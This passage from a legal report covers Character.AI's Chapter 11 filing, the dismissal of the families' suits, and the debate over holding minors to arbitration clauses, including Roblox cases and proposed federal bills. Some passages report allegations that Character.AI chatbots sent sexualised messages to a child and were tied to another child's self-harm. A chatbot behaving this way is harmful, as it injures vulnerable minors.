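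The next day, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the service running, and would otherwise wind it down. It expected the sale process to finish by the end of November or early December. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's intellectual property.

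In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its failure to generate enough cash on high costs, together with "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", and said AI entertainment was expensive to develop. The filing does not show how much the family settlements contributed to the shortfall.

Garcia's side dismissed her case on 15 October 2026, after receiving the required approvals. The Texas case ended on a joint motion on 21 October, according to Moen. Both dismissals were "with prejudice", which prevents the plaintiffs from bringing the same claims again. Because the terms are undisclosed, it is unclear what the Texas families received or whether Character.AI had paid its share before it entered bankruptcy. Google, also part of the settlement, was not in bankruptcy. The Texas docket contains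 no ruling on whether the chatbots harmed J.F. or B.R.

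## Should companies be able to hold minors to arbitration clauses?

### Rulings since the motion

On 30 September 2025, about five months after Payne sent the Texas claims to arbitration, another judge in the same federal district released a minor from an arbitration clause. In *Bishop v. SZ DJI*, a family sued over a personal injury after buying a camera drone. Only the minor son had downloaded the drone's app and accepted its terms. As Volker (2025) reports in *Arbitration in the Fifth*, the judge found that the son had validly cancelled the agreement. Courts sometimes hold people to a contract they never signed because they benefited from it, but the judge ruled that the parents could not be bound this way because their son's cancellation had left no valid agreement.

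Volker mentions no delegation clause in *Bishop*, which is probably the important difference from A.F.'s case. The same roundup covers disputes over a mortgage and a car purchase that did involve such clauses, and judges in Louisiana and Mississippi ordered arbitration in both.

The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2026) sent all of a California family's claims to arbitration in a case with very different facts. In *Garcia v. Roblox*, a separate case from Megan Garcia's, two parents and their daughter R.G. accused the gaming platform Roblox of secretly collecting children's data. According to their own complaint, the parents had downloaded the app, helped set up R.G.'s account and supervised her use of it. Each parent also opened an account in March 2025, on a screen that mentioned the arbitration clause directly below the sign-up button.

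R.G. argued that she had cancelled her agreement. The court accepted that filing a lawsuit can show that a person intends to cancel, but held her to the clause for two reasons. First, her parents had agreed to it, and California law allows a court to extend a parent's agreement to a child where that is fair. Second, she had kept using Roblox for months after suing, until 8 September 2025, so she was still benefiting from the contract. Character.AI had also made the argument about continued use, but with much weaker evidence.

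The order is harder to reconcile with K.F.C.'s case against Snap. Roblox's 2025 terms gave the arbitrator any claim that the terms were "void or voidable". On Easterbrook's reasoning, the arbitrator should have ruled on R.G.'s cancellation, but the court ruled on it first, and against her. It did not help the family's case that they filed their opposition late and over the word limit, and called the terms unfair without pointing to a specific clause.

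Roblox did worse against Damien Uhl, a father who sued on his own behalf in *Murphy v. Roblox*. He said the company had misled him into thinking the platform was safe for his children. His daughter's account showed more than 160 purchases of Robux, the platform's currency, and Roblox argued that he had accepted its terms with every purchase. Uhl denied making some of them but did not specifically deny making about 130 others. In its *Order Denying Defendant Roblox Corporation's Renewed Motion to Compel* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California refused to infer that he had made even one. Roblox had the burden of proof, and it had no evidence that Uhl had let his daughter buy Robux on his behalf.

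Judge Todd Robinson added that Roblox had waived arbitration by first asking him to dismiss the case on its merits. The Ninth Circuit upheld his decision on that ground in September 2026, over a dissent. *Play Now, Arbitrate Later* (Sandy, 2026) advises companies to "arbitrate first and litigate second" to avoid the same result. Character.AI asked for arbitration three months after the Texas families sued, so the families would have struggled to argue that it had waived arbitration.

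In one of two other disputes about children's data or money, the Ninth Circuit told a judge in April 2026 to reconsider parts of an education company's request for arbitration. Berg (2026) reported in *Parents Must Prove They Can't Refuse Arbitration, 9th Circ. Says* that the judge had misallocated the burden of proving whether the parties had agreed.

The other appeal came from the developer of Bloxflip, a website where children allegedly gambled with Robux. He argued that the children were bound to arbitrate (Mealey's *‘Robux’ Gambling Game Developer Says Kids Bound By Arbitration Agreement*, 2026). In October 2026, when he asked for a trial on whether they had agreed, one judge wondered if he wanted nine-year-olds to attest to whether they had entered a contract (Law360's *9th Circ. Doubts Kids Agreed To Arb. Roblox Gambling Claims*). No decision had been reported by early December.

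Most of these results depended on who accepted the terms. In the drone case, only a child had accepted them, and he cancelled his acceptance. The Garcias had accepted Roblox's terms themselves, but Roblox could not prove that Uhl had. By that test, J.F. and B.R. had a strong argument, because neither mother had accepted anything. But they still had to get a judge to hear it, and these rulings offer little help with that. The Garcias argued that Roblox's delegation clause was unclear, but they lost, and neither *Bishop* nor *Murphy* depended on such a clause.

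### A.F.'s objections

In her written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, A.F. said that a ban on these clauses would "help clarify what is already legally true in most states". That overstates the protection minors have, since their contracts stand until someone cancels them. A ban would therefore change the law, and it would help families like R.G.'s, whose cancellation failed. A.F. was too pessimistic about when minors can cancel, which she described as once they turn 18. In Texas they can cancel before then and for a reasonable time afterwards, as the judge in *Bishop* noted.

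A.F.'s argument about who runs the process is stronger, although Character.AI could not pick the arbitrator alone. Under the JAMS Streamlined Rules, if the two sides cannot agree on an arbitrator, JAMS sends them a list of candidates, and each side can strike a name and rank the others. In Claims Journal's *Roblox Wants Deluge of Child Sex Abuse Cases Moved Out of Court* (2026), Julia Duncan of the American Association for Justice, a group of plaintiffs' lawyers, made the narrower complaint that companies gain control by choosing the firm that runs the arbitration.

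Her objection to secrecy is stronger when many families make similar claims. By June 2026, Roblox faced more than 150 child-safety lawsuits in one consolidated federal proceeding, and others in state courts. If each family had to arbitrate separately and privately, other parents would find it harder to learn what the company had known. Court proceedings don't guarantee openness either, since A.F.'s own case returned to court and then settled on undisclosed terms.

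A.F. wrote that 99% of US adults are "completely unaware" that they have accepted arbitration clauses in technology companies' terms. She cited Roseanna Sommers's *What Do Consumers Understand About Predispute Arbitration Agreements?* (2023), a survey of 1,071 US adults. More than 97% of respondents had opened an account with a company that requires arbitration. Of the respondents who thought they had never agreed to arbitrate, over 99% probably had, so the 99% figure applies to that group rather than to all adults.

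The survey still supports her broader point that people accept these clauses without knowing it, and a ten-year-old is unlikely to notice what most adults miss. But courts enforce the clauses against adults who never read them, so ignorance alone does not get anyone out of arbitration. The law does give children a right to cancel, but that right is worth much less if a child has to go to arbitration to use it, as J.F. did.

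### The case for arbitration

Companies defend arbitration mainly as cheaper and quicker than going to court. Roblox has described its agreement as "consumer friendly and cost effective" in court filings, according to Claims Journal. A family with a modest claim may not find a lawyer willing to take it to trial.

Both sides can cite research on how consumers fare in arbitration. In its *Arbitration Study* (2015), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau examined disputes over financial products filed in 2010 and 2011. Most ended without an arbitrator's decision. Consumers won some relief in 32 of the 158 disputes where an arbitrator ruled on their claims and the bureau could identify the result. Companies won relief in 93% of the disputes where an arbitrator ruled on company claims. *Fairer, Faster, Better II* (2020), written by Nam Pham and Mary Donovan and published by the legal reform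 arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that consumers who brought claims won more often, received more money and waited less time in arbitration than in court.

Neither study fairly tests arbitration itself. Companies' claims are often for unpaid debts, which are easier to prove than a consumer's complaint, and people who go to court may have different kinds of disputes from those who arbitrate. Both studies are also poor guides to a child's claim for psychological injury, for which the families need evidence about how the product works and what the company knew.

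Arbitration clauses can also help companies avoid class actions. *ARBITRATION UNLOCKED* (2026), a National Law Review article on the *Garcia* ruling, tells businesses that a well-written clause can mean defending one claim instead of "sweeping high-exposure class liability". This matters less for J.F. and B.R., whose mothers were bringing individual injury claims, than in data cases, where each user may have lost very little and few would sue alone.

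J.F.'s award is good evidence that an arbitrator can be fair to a child. An arbitrator working under a system that Character.AI had chosen ruled against the company, whereas a federal judge ruled against R.G. Supporters of arbitration could reasonably say that A.F. won in the forum she distrusted, but she won only permission to go back to court, after months of delay and a deposition that she says harmed her son.

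Any savings in cost and time also don't require a clause that binds children in advance, because a family can agree to arbitrate after a dispute begins, when the parents know what happened and have a lawyer to advise them. Companies would lose the power to insist on arbitration, but that power is hard to justify when the only person who agreed to the clause was a child.

Meta and Snap, which also face claims about predators on their platforms, have both chosen not to enforce their arbitration clauses, according to Claims Journal. Snap made this choice even though its 2022 win in K.F.C.'s appeal gave it a better precedent for enforcement than most companies had.

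### What the 2022 law covers

Congress has already restricted arbitration for some claims. The Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act, passed in 2022, lets a person who alleges either kind of misconduct go to court despite an earlier arbitration agreement. It also requires a judge to decide whether the Act applies, even if a delegation clause gives that decision to an arbitrator. If the Texas families' claims had fallen under the Act, they would have avoided the obstacle that led them to concede.

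Roblox has lost at least two rulings of this kind in San Mateo County, California. In October 2025 Judge Nina Shapirshteyn refused to send a father's child-exploitation lawsuit to arbitration. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, but lawyers for dozens of other families saw hers as a precedent, as Romero and Kofsky (2025) reported in *Judge rules against Roblox, keeping alleged abuse case in the public eye*. The Capitol Forum's *Roblox* (2025) noted that she had relied on federal law and that the decision was "not necessarily precedential".

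The second ruling, in early 2026, applied the 2022 Act to Roblox and the messaging service Discord. The case concerned the grooming, kidnapping and sexual assault of a ten-year-old girl, according to Anapol Weiss (2026), a law firm that announced the decision as a victory. By June the companies were appealing against several such rulings. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Claims Journal that the parents had "persuasive arguments".

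In that case an adult had used the platforms to reach a child. The Act less clearly covers a chatbot that produces sexual messages by itself. Its definition of sexual assault requires a sexual act or physical contact, which rules out text on a screen. Its definition of sexual harassment is broader and covers conduct alleged to be sexual harassment under federal, tribal or state law. But those laws mostly deal with settings such as work, school and housing, and they are written for harassment by a person.

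The Texas families could have argued that the company was responsible for the messages because it designed the system that wrote them. They had already pleaded that its conduct broke laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors. This argument is plausible for B.R., whose claims centred on sexualised conversations, and weaker for J.F., whose most serious allegations concerned self-harm. Timing would not have been a problem for either child. The Act covers disputes that arose after it took effect in March 2022, and both children began using Character.AI later. (The Ninth Circuit interpreted the timing rule in *Combs v. Netflix* in July 2026, as Morrison Foerster (2026) reported.)

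### Proposals for a wider ban

Booker asked A.F. about a much broader measure, a ban on forced arbitration in cases involving AI and minors. She answered "absolutely" when asked if it would help hold companies accountable. Such a ban would cover self-harm as well as sexual content, and nobody would have to decide whether a chatbot can harass someone. It would also apply regardless of whether a child had kept using the service or a parent had helped with the account.

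Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would create a right to sue, but that alone would not keep those claims out of arbitration, because courts regularly send claims under federal statutes to arbitration unless Congress has said otherwise. The bill also addresses contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, so it could affect both Character.AI's arbitration clause and its liability cap. It had evidently not become law by 30 November 2026, when *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), a call for legislation by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, stated that no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it.

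Hawley and Durbin introduced another bill in November 2026, ahead of a congressional hearing on Roblox. It would let families of people harmed by technology products go to court even if they had accepted terms requiring arbitration, according to CBS News' *Hawley, Durbin introduce Roblox safety bill ahead of first-ever congressional hearing* (2026). This bill is closer to what A.F. wanted, and it is not limited to chatbots or children. Katie Britt, a Republican senator from Alabama, also defended families' right to fight technology companies over harm to their children that month, as Yaffee (2026) reported in *Katie Britt to Big Tech*.

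States have less freedom to act because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state rules that treat arbitration agreements worse than other contracts. Legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), but a state ban on arbitration clauses for children's chatbot claims would probably fail under the Act. Minors' ordinary right to cancel contracts survives because it applies to every kind of contract.

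Businesses value this federal rule because it stops each state from setting its own limits on arbitration. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) relied on it to argue against SB 365, a California law that ended the automatic pause in state court cases during appeals over arbitration. The Chamber argued that California was discriminating against arbitration by making a pause harder to get than in other appeals. In April 2025, the California Court of Appeal refused to pause the case in which the Chamber had filed its brief.

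SB 365 addresses delays caused by appeals, which a ban alone would not prevent. Roblox and Discord could appeal even after judges ruled their clauses unenforceable under federal law. One father told Claims Journal in June 2026 that his lawsuit over the alleged grooming of his 13-year-old son had been stalled since the previous year. Under *Coinbase*, a company's appeal still automatically pauses a case in federal court. Unless Congress also changes that rule, a family could defeat the arbitration clause and still face the kind of delay that persuaded A.F. to stop resisting.
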